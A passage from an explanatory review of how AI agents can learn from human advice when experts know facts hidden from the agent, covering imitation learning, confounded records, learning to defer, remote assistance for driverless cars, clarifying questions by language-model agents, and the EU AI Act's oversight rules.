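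An agent that practises during training does not have this problem, because it learns from histories that its own actions produced. It can ask the expert what she would do in those situations, as in DAgger, or it can adjust its behaviour until the results resemble the expert's. Swamy and colleagues prove that with an expert to ask, the agent's average shortfall per step is eventually at most

εH,

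where ε is the error that remains in the long run and H is the most it can cost the expert to recover from one mistake. If the history eventually reveals the hidden fact and the agent's policies can make use of it, ε goes to zero. For an agent trained only on recordings, the bound adds up all its errors, including those it made before it could have known better, and in some tasks nothing stronger is true.

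They also trained simulated robots to run at a target speed that only the expert knew, though the robots could observe whether they were too fast or too slow. Giving the robots a memory of the last five time steps made behavioural cloning worse but did not much reduce the reward of those trained with DAgger. The averages come from only four runs, but other researchers had reported the same latching in the steering, braking and acceleration of driving programs.

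If the facts don't change, the agent may be able to do without the expert after training, as long as she or a realistic simulator was available during it. Swamy and colleagues deliberately chose fixed facts. An agent can't improve its estimate of a fact that keeps changing and shows its effects for only one step, as in Zhang and Bareinboim's hospital.

### Experts who never have to look

A teacher who already knows a fact hidden from the student never shows how to find it. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) illustrates this with a corridor with a goal at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. The student sees only the nearest squares, so from the middle it learns to step left or right at random, which is the average of what the teacher would do. In a corridor that extends ten squares each way, a student that sees one square ahead and remembers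 what it has seen needs 91 steps on average, compared with 19 for an agent that picks a direction and turns back if necessary.

How much the expert's extra information matters depends on how quickly hidden facts change. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) trained simulated walking robots to copy experts that could see the full state. Their theory predicts that copying works about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning when movements have predictable results, because the robot can then work out the state from recent observations. Random disturbances keep changing the state in ways the robot has to discover, and copying became less competitive as the researchers added noise to the motors. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024) treats this difficulty as a trade-off. An expert who uses more private information performs better but is harder to imitate, so the paper recommends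 an expert who stays close to what the student could do.

A more direct remedy is to teach the student to look at the relevant part of its input. *Look Before You LEAP* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer questions about large images. The student receives the whole image, and its teacher, a copy of the same model, receives an enlarged crop of the relevant part. That part typically makes up 1.1% of what the student processes and 68% of what the teacher does. Enlarging it raises the original model's accuracy from 50.6% to 77.2%.

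Students that learned from such teachers copied their confidence. Under four published methods, they agreed with false statements about an image 14 to 28 percentage points more often than the original model did. They used their zoom tool on 7% to 59% of questions, while the original model used it on all of them. Dai and colleagues divide the student's training error into a fitting error, which more training reduces, and an observation residual, which stays the same until the student sees more. The residual comes from images that look alike to the student but different to the teacher. Their method rewards the student for zooming in on the right area, and it beat an earlier method by an average of 5.5 points across six tests with the smaller of two models.

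That remedy works because the student's image already contained the details, but a physician's impression of a patient's mood may not be in anything the agent receives.

### How hidden facts distort a world model

Recorded decisions can also mislead an agent that doesn't imitate the expert and learns only how the world works. Park and Lee describe a clinic where physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else, but the records leave out age. In one version, treatment 0 would cure the youngest 40% of patients, while treatment 1 would cure only the youngest 20%.

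| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate in the records | 0 | 0.25 |
| Recovery rate if everyone received it | 0.4 | 0.2 |

An agent that trusted the records would give everyone treatment 1 and cure half as many patients as it could. A million more records would make the agent more certain of this choice without correcting it.

Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, show where such models go wrong. If z is the hidden fact, a model fitted to records learns

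p(s′ | s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, z, a) p(z | s, a).

The last factor is the probability of the hidden fact among cases where the expert chose action a. In the clinic, everyone who received treatment 0 was old. An agent that gives every patient treatment 0 will treat people of all ages, so the model's prediction does not apply to them.

Even with age added, the records would contain no evidence of how treatment 0 affects young patients, because none ever received it. The clinic needs new data. A trial with 100 patients in each group would probably reveal the difference between 40% and 20%. Schulte and Poupart's argument that an agent can trust results from actions it chose itself also applies here.

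After the trial, the agent could give everyone treatment 0 and would have no reason to consult the physicians, because the patients the physicians would have given treatment 1 do better on treatment 0, and the oldest patients recover on neither. So a hidden fact can make the records misleading even when the agent doesn't need to know it to choose a treatment. In Zhang and Bareinboim's hospital example, by contrast, the agent still needs to know which kind of patient it is treating, even after a trial.

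### When copying works anyway

An agent can sometimes imitate an expert successfully without seeing everything she sees, and *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the conditions. Its example uses drone footage of motorway traffic, which shows the cars' positions and speeds but not the tail lights that drivers react to. In a simplified version, the driver always acts correctly and scores 1. The tail light is equally likely to be on or off, and the footage doesn't show it, so the driver's choices look like coin tosses. An agent that matches the frequencies of those choices exactly scores 0.5.

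Copying is safe if the agent has the same inputs as the expert. Zhang and colleagues give a more general condition, which is that the facts the agent observes account for every connection between the expert's action and the outcome, apart from the action's own effect. If this holds, the agent can match the expert by copying how she acts on those facts. If it doesn't, no method can guarantee a match from the recordings and a causal diagram alone, although the particular probabilities sometimes make one possible. The condition fails in the tail light example because the light affects both the driver's action and the danger. If it affected only the driver, the agent could ignore it. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a corresponding condition for a series of decisions.

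Extra information in recordings can also make a learner perform worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a program that learns to drive from video in which a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The program may learn to brake only when the light is on, and so never start braking. This is causal confusion, in which an agent mistakes something that accompanies the expert's action for its cause. The paper also cites an experiment in a driving game where an agent given its past positions predicted human driving better than one without them. When it drove, however, it covered about half the distance and had about twice as many collisions.

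In the dashboard example, the agent can see every relevant fact, so it does not need an expert permanently. De Haan and colleagues train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs. To find the right subset, they either ask an expert about the states where the candidate subsets lead to the most different actions, or let the agent try the candidates and compare the rewards. The first method needed far fewer expert queries than DAgger. But *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes causal confusion as a continuing hazard, including for recent robots that follow spoken or written instructions. Apart from questioning an expert throughout training, which is laborious, each case of causal confusion has so far needed its own fix.

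### Getting more out of confounded records

If a trial is impossible, the hospital can still use its records to calculate a range for each treatment's recovery rate. In Park and Lee's clinic, 80% of patients never received treatment 0, and none, some or all of them might have recovered on it, so its true recovery rate lies between 0 and 0.8. The same reasoning puts treatment 1 between 0.2 and 0.4. Because the ranges overlap, the hospital cannot tell from its records which treatment is better, but it can tell that treatment 0 deserves a test.

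*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) extends the upper end of such ranges to long tasks. For each action, the method uses the recorded results where the expert took it, and assumes the best possible reward and next state where she did something else. The agent still has to practise, but it needs less practice because it gets a bonus for reaching states that, given the records, could be valuable. The bonus does not change which policy is best. In simulated robot tasks, this consistently beat practice without the bonus and two methods that used the recordings but ignored hidden facts.

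Stronger conclusions require stronger assumptions. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes sensitivity analysis, in which an analyst assumes a limit on how strongly a hidden fact could affect both treatment and outcome, then calculates the range of results consistent with that limit. If the range is wide, she should collect new data. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos instead use proximal causal inference, as Wang and colleagues did for their super-policy. This correction works only if different hidden facts leave distinguishable traces in the observations that stand in for them. Observations from earlier visits would contain no trace of a mood that is new today. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos correct the model's rewards but not its transitions, which remain averages over the expert's choices.

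Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate facts that only the expert knows from disturbances that nobody sees. In their example, an airline's experts set ticket prices with seasonal demand in mind, and fluctuating costs then push the prices up or down. An agent that copies the prices would copy the fluctuations too. Their method predicts each price from events at least k steps earlier, which recent cost changes cannot have affected, and uses the rest of the history to estimate demand. They prove that the agent's total shortfall over T steps is at most

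T²(cεν + 2δ).

Here ε is the error from learning, ν is large when old events are a poor guide to the present, and c depends on the disturbances. The remaining term, δ, measures how much the expert's private information differs from what can be inferred from the history. More data can shrink ε but not δ.

In Shao and colleagues' simulation, demand changed about every 30 steps. Their method came closest to the expert when the agent could use events one step old. When the agent had to rely on events 20 steps old, the method did little better than one that ignored demand. They warn that their assumptions often fail in healthcare, and that the right value of k generally cannot be checked against the data.

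Records are also more useful when the people in them behave differently from one another. Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026) found in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* that models learned from recordings became more accurate as the recorded agents' behaviour varied more. If some of the clinic's physicians had preferred treatment 0 for young patients, its records would have contained the missing evidence.

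Even with a perfectly corrected model, the agent still has to find out what is true of each patient.

### Measuring the fact, or asking for it

In Zhang and Bareinboim's hospital example, the agent cannot see a patient's mood or finances because of privacy concerns. If patients answered a form with one question about each, the agent could do as well as it does with the physician's advice.

The agent needs both answers. If it learns only the patient's mood, the two treatments still look equally good, so the gain is zero. If it learns only whether she is poor, the gain is 0.05. A hospital that tested these questions one at a time could easily decide that neither is worth asking. If each answer is wrong 10% of the time, the errors combine so that the agent picks the right treatment for 82% of patients, and the chance of a good result at a low hormone level falls from 0.85 to 0.74.

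The physician's advice is more private than the form. It shows only whether the patient's mood and money match, and an agent that hears it still gives her a 50% chance of being poor. Memory reduces her privacy, because an agent that infers a lasting fact from her results learns something she may have wanted to withhold.

Another advantage of asking the physician for a fact instead of a decision is that the fact means the same thing even if the physician starts prescribing differently. The agent can also store a fact such as "the patient lost her job on Monday" and use it at the next visit.

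*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) notes that recording every relevant factor may be too expensive or impossible. But leaving out even one can greatly reduce performance. Juliani and colleagues removed one of eleven readings, the angle of the thigh joint, from a simulated hopping robot. Trained with an otherwise standard method, the robot performed less than half as well as one with all eleven. Sometimes a rough substitute for the missing information is enough. In the simple pricing and advertising simulations of *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents that could see a signal related to the hidden fact earned about 65% more than agents that could not.

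Knowledge that people cannot put into words is the hardest to replace. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos list severe symptoms, early warning signs and clinical intuition among the unrecorded influences on doctors. A form can include the symptoms and probably many of the warning signs, but not an intuition whose basis the doctor doesn't know. Similarly, the gamblers in the Greedy Casino could have said which machine they were about to play but not why. The person's decision may be the only available measurement of such knowledge.

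A camera or microphone might pick up the cue the doctor is responding to. Engineers could then train the agent on the recordings without first identifying the cue. The recordings would not help if the cue came from touch, or from something a patient would tell only a doctor she trusted.

### Which hidden facts an agent can recover

An agent can recover a hidden fact only if something it observes before acting would have been different had the fact been different. The source of that evidence varies:

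| Hidden fact | What can replace the person's advice | When this fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lasts, and affects results the agent observes | Memory of earlier results | Few visits, weak effects, or mistakes that do permanent harm |
| Lasts, and the agent must copy an expert who knows it | Memory, with practice during training | Training only on recordings |
| Distorts the records but does not change which action is best | A trial, or the agent's own experience | Experiments are impossible or unsafe |
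| New at each decision, and someone can measure or state it | A sensor or a direct question | Cost, privacy or unreliable answers |
| New at each decision, and apparent only in a person's judgment | Nothing | — |

Only the facts in the last row require a person's judgment indefinitely, and only if they would change the agent's action. A new sensor may move a fact from this row to the one above. A hospital can check whether this has happened by repeating Alur and colleagues' swapping test after each addition to its records.

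## What each view implies for human oversight

If advice is training data, as one of the four views holds, a hospital's physicians do most of their work before the agent treats anyone. They supply records, test the agent on new cases and correct it until it does well enough. Afterwards, the hospital needs people to check results and retrain the agent when a new drug arrives. Having a physician approve every treatment would take time without improving anything.

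If advice reveals hidden facts, the hospital needs a physician to see the patient at every visit and state a decision that the agent can use. If advice protects against traps, physicians must be on call from the first day. They have to stay on call even though the agent asks them less often as more situations become familiar, as in the guarantees of Kosoy and of Plaut and colleagues. If the agent should pursue the patient's goal, the patient's input matters more than the physician's, and the patient needs a way to say what she wants, change her mind and refuse.

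A hospital can combine these designs, since they need different people at different times. They conflict mainly over who has the last word.

### Consulting, deferring and vetoing

People use "human in the loop" for at least three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the treatment | When it improves results |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | The agent, after hearing the person's decision | The person's decision carries useful information, even if the decision is poor |
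| Deferring | The person | The person decides better than the agent in this kind of case |
| Veto | The agent, unless the person blocks its choice | The person recognises harmful proposals, and harm costs much more than delay |

An agent has reason to consult a person who may know facts it cannot observe. It has reason to defer to her only if she also uses what she knows well, which Zhang and Bareinboim's simulated physicians do not.

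The argument from traps supports deferring to humans in unfamiliar situations, and can support giving them a veto. Suppose an agent proposes 20 harmful treatments in 1,000. A physician blocks 15 of them, but also blocks 49 of the 980 good ones. If allowing a harmful treatment is as bad as blocking a good one, her veto makes things worse. If it is ten times as bad, her veto is clearly worth having. A veto therefore makes most sense for irreversible actions.

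The argument from goals implies that the patient should be able to veto her own treatment, because her refusal, as in the off-switch game, is evidence about what the treatment is worth to her.

Two other reasons for human authority don't depend on information. One is accountability. When a treatment goes wrong, somebody should have to explain the decision and answer for it, and a hospital cannot discipline a program. The other is legitimacy, since some decisions are acceptable only if the right person makes them. An agent that could predict with certainty that a patient would agree to surgery would still need to ask her, because predicting her consent is not the same as getting it. Similarly, a defendant may be entitled to have a judge decide on bail even if an algorithm predicts misconduct better.

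This kind of authority can lead to worse results. A hospital may reasonably accept that, but it should then justify the arrangement by accountability or legitimacy, without claiming that it makes patients healthier.

### A budget for advice

Even where consulting helps, physicians have limited time. Zhang and Bareinboim therefore describe a hybrid agent that looks at the patient's hormone level at each visit and decides whether to ask the physician for advice. If it asks, it chooses a treatment using both the hormone level and the physician's intended treatment; otherwise it uses the hormone level alone. The hospital sets a limit δ on the share of time in which the agent may use advice. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of a car that may ask its driver for input during at most 10% of the expected driving time.

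To find the best policy, write φ(s, x′, x, a) for the discounted number of visits at which the hormone level is s, the physician intends x′ and the agent does x. The last symbol, a, is 1 if the agent uses advice and 0 if it works alone. The agent maximises

Σ R(s, x′, x) φ(s, x′, x, a),

where R is the average reward for doing x when the level is s and the physician intends x′. The visits must be consistent with the transition probabilities, and the budget requires that

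Σ φ(s, x′, x, 1) ≤ δ Σ φ(s, x′, x, a).

The left side counts only the visits with advice, and the right side counts all of them.

Two more constraints let the agent use the physician's intention only after asking for it. The agent's decision whether to ask must not depend on that intention, and neither must its choice of treatment when it works alone. Without the budget and these two constraints, the problem is a linear program, which computers solve easily. The two constraints make it a polynomial program, which is harder to solve, though good approximate methods exist.

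In the simulated hospital, the total reward rises with the budget as follows:

| Limit on advice (δ) | Total reward | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 12,162 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 13,023 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 15,580 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 18,736 | 88% |
| Constant advice | 19,650 | 100% |

The gain is almost proportional to the budget because advice adds 0.30 to the chance of a good result at either hormone level, so no visit is an especially good time to ask. A small budget would achieve more in a hospital where some visits needed advice much more than others. If advice added 0.30 at a low level and nothing at a high one, and half of all visits were at each level, a budget of 0.5 would be enough to get the whole gain.

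Instead of a limit, the hospital could set a penalty for each question. In *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) do this for the reverse case, in which a machine advises a person who may ignore it, with a penalty of β for each piece of advice. They prove that the best policy gives advice only when advising now and acting optimally afterwards is worth at least β more than giving no further advice during the task. Raising β restricts advice to the most critical moments. Similarly, the hospital could have its agent ask only when the expected benefit to the patient exceeds the value of the physician's time.

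### Learning to defer

Another line of research, called learning to defer, studies which cases an AI should hand over entirely. A router sends each case either to a person or to the AI. Developers train the router and the AI's policy together, so that the AI can specialise in cases people find difficult. Early versions dealt with classification, where every training example comes with the correct answer. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to choosing actions, where the records contain only the result of the action taken. One variant also sends people the cases that look unlike the training data, on the grounds that people often adapt better to new situations.

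Such a system can easily hand over too few cases if it learns from confounded records. *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (Gao and Yin, 2023) gives essentially this example: half of the patients gain 2 points with a treatment and nothing without it, while the other half gain 1 point without the treatment and nothing with it. The records don't show which half a patient belongs to. Treating everyone gives an average gain of 1 point, while a physician who chooses correctly for 80% of each half achieves 1.2.

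However, the patients she treated gained 1.6 points on average, because she mostly treated the ones who would benefit. An AI that assumed every patient would gain this much would conclude that it could beat her by treating everyone, but doing so would lower the average gain across all patients from 1.2 points to 1.

Gao and Yin's method assumes a limit, Γ, on how much hidden facts could have changed the odds that the person chose a given treatment. It then evaluates the AI by the worst result consistent with both the records and that limit. In the example, Γ is 4 and the worst case for treating everyone is 1 point, so the system correctly leaves the patients to the physician. If the true probabilities were available, the system would defer to the person whenever her expected result, minus the cost of her time, was better than the AI's.

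Gao and Yin tested the method on data about loan applicants and stroke patients. It worked best when Γ was about right, and it still helped, though less, when Γ was too high. In a separate simulation, setting Γ too low for a group of people with different amounts of hidden information removed the improvement. Gao and Yin created the confounding in every experiment, including one that used real people's answers, so the results don't show how much hidden information real loan officers or physicians use.

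Deferring can also waste information that consulting would use. In Zhang and Bareinboim's hospital, the agent alone does better than the physician, so a perfect router would never send her a patient, and the hospital would lose the whole benefit of consulting her. In Gao and Yin's example, consulting has no advantage over deferring, because an agent that heard the physician's decision could do no better than follow it. Deferring is then simpler and makes clear who made the decision.

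### Remote assistance for driverless vehicles

Driverless taxi companies already employ people to advise their cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes staff who answer questions from its cars, which can use or reject the advice. In February 2026, about 70 of these staff were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

Other companies differ in whether remote staff only advise the vehicle or can also control it. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told US senator Edward Markey that a truck follows a suggestion only when it can find a safe way to do so, and pulls over safely if nobody answers. At May Mobility, staff can also approve manoeuvres outside the vehicle's usual behaviour, which is closer to a veto. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report on seven companies by Markey's office, Tesla's staff can drive a car themselves at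 up to 10 miles per hour.

The delay limits what staff can help with. According to Waymo's letter to the senator, staff take seconds on average to answer, and the car usually resolves its question before the answer arrives. Staff can therefore report a fact that will still be true several seconds later, such as a road closure, but they cannot warn the car in time about a cyclist who has just swerved. Waymo does not use them to avoid collisions.

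An incident in Austin, Texas, in January 2026 shows a weakness in letting the car decide. The NTSB, which investigates US transport accidents, reports that a Waymo car stopped near a school bus and sent a staff member in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The staff member answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

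All seven companies had assured Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. A car can do this when the advice conflicts with something it detects clearly, such as a pedestrian in the suggested path. In Austin, the car had less basis for rejecting the answer, because the answer concerned the fact it was trying to establish. Suppose a car estimates a 90% probability that a bus's signals are active, and staff answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the probability should still be 16%. That is far too high to drive on when children may be crossing, so the car should wait or ask a second person. The car therefore needs a model of how reliable its advisers are, and should require more certainty when a mistake could be fatal.

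Nobody outside the seven companies can tell how much their vehicles depend on this help, because none of them disclosed how often staff intervene. Waymo says its cars request help much less often per mile than they used to, as one would expect if many requests concern things the cars can learn. But The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars, by then in 15 US cities, still encountered situations they had no script for. If a company halves its requests per mile but triples its miles, its staff still have to answer 50% more requests.

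Remote assistance also makes it less clear who is driving. The autonomous-vehicle safety specialist Philip Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that supplying even "one additional input" can make somebody a driver. On that view, a company cannot settle who is responsible just by calling the input advice.

### Agents that should ask their users

Language-model agents often lack information that only the user has, such as a spending limit or the intended readers of a report. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) classifies these gaps by whether they cause the task to fail, lead to a valid result the user didn't intend, or make no difference. By the value-of-information argument, only the first two kinds are worth asking about.

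Current agents rarely ask clarifying questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who leave some of their requirements unsaid. On tasks that involve finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model did so in more than 5%.

When agents did ask questions, they often asked about the wrong thing. Of 609 questions from all the models, 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, 53% concerned one the user had already stated, and the rest concerned no requirement. On information tasks, agents that asked about a missing requirement went on to meet it in only 10 of 33 cases. They met the same requirements 61% of the time when they worked from the original request. Part of this gap may come from the simulated users, because agents can learn only what the users' answers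 reveal.

The same agents asked for permission much more often. On tasks that involve taking an action, they asked the user a question, mostly for confirmation, in 78% of cases where the user wanted to review the action first, and they asked in 16% of cases where the user told them to go ahead. A user who is asked to approve a finished order can reject it, but may never have had a chance to mention the requirement the agent missed.

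Other tests suggest that agents fail to ask in more than one kind of task. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), some agents that had to sort an object without knowing the sorting rule just picked a box. *AM-Bench* (2026) compares complete instructions for 48 tasks with versions in which goals, context or constraints are ambiguous or missing. It also finds that the same change to the software around a model can help one model complete tasks and hinder another.

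Training can help an agent choose better questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model that learned to favour relevant questions that users could answer about software tasks. It matched the performance of GPT-5, a 2025 model, while asking an average of 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1. This combines two of the views about advice, since an agent can learn in training which questions are useful but still has to get the answers from each user.

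### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output and watch for malfunctions. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

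These rules fit the arguments from irreversible harm and from legitimacy better than the argument from hidden facts. They give people the power to override a system, but they don't require the system to use what those people know. A hospital could comply by giving its physicians a stop button and a clear display, without ever asking them about the patient. If Article 14 applied to the simulated hospital, its physicians could also overrule the agent every time, which would cancel the benefit of consulting them.

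### What can spoil advice

Under the Act, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

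A physician's answer is less useful as evidence if she sometimes repeats the agent's own proposal. In the earlier example, the physician recommended a drug for 80% of patients under severe stress and 20% of the others, and her advice raised the average chance of recovery from 0.55 to 0.63. If the agent first shows her its proposal to give everyone the drug, and she repeats it half of the time, she will recommend the drug for 90% of the stressed patients and 60% of the others. Even an agent that allows for this can reach only 0.59, which halves the benefit of her advice. An agent that mistook her agreement for an independent opinion would also become too confident.

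People may also lose skills they no longer use. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so other changes between the two periods, such as in workload, may explain part of the drop.

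If such losses are common, they are a particular problem for the design in which the agent asks fewer questions over time. The theorems about mentors assume that the mentor's ability stays the same, but a physician who has treated few patients in ten years may no longer know what to do when the agent asks her about an unfamiliar one. The hospital could keep her in practice by leaving some patients to her. If the agent succeeds with 80% of patients and she with 70%, giving her a tenth of them would mean one fewer good result per 100 patients. That may be reasonable if it keeps her competent to advise, though the hospital would have to justify it to the patients concerned.

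Finally, people may change their answers when they find out how the agent uses them. A physician who knows that the agent does the opposite of what she says, and who still trusts her own judgment, can get her way by stating the opposite of what she wants. Suppose a share q of the physicians in Zhang and Bareinboim's hospital do this. For patients with a low hormone level, the average chance of a good result falls to

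0.85 − 0.6q.

When half the physicians answer strategically, the chance is 0.55, the same as if the agent ignored them all. When more than half do, the agent does harm by reversing their answers.

If the hospital kept the reversal secret, its physicians would not understand the system they were supposed to oversee. It would do better to tell them how their decisions have turned out, so that some might learn to make the right choice themselves. It should also keep checking the agent's averages against recent results.

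### Recording the person's judgment first

The hospital can partly remedy several of these problems by recording the physician's decision before she sees the agent's. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that people may change their minds several times while thinking, and that only the final choice counts as the intended action. The system should therefore ask for her decision once she is ready to act, rather than record her first impression.

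After recording the clinician's decision, the system can show her the agent's proposal. If she objects because the agent lacks a fact, such as an allergy, she should enter that fact so the agent can reconsider. If she objects because the patient has refused or the treatment could do permanent harm, she should be able to stop the treatment. This separation lets the hospital use her information without letting her overrule the agent on every point, and it preserves her authority where it matters most.

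The recorded decisions also let the hospital check whether it still needs the advice. It can rerun Alur and colleagues' swapping test on opinions the agent has not influenced. If a physician often changes her decision after seeing the proposal, the hospital can compare both decisions with the results to see whether the changes help. Drivers' remote assistants and busy emergency physicians may not have time to answer first in every case, but a random sample of cases is enough for these checks.
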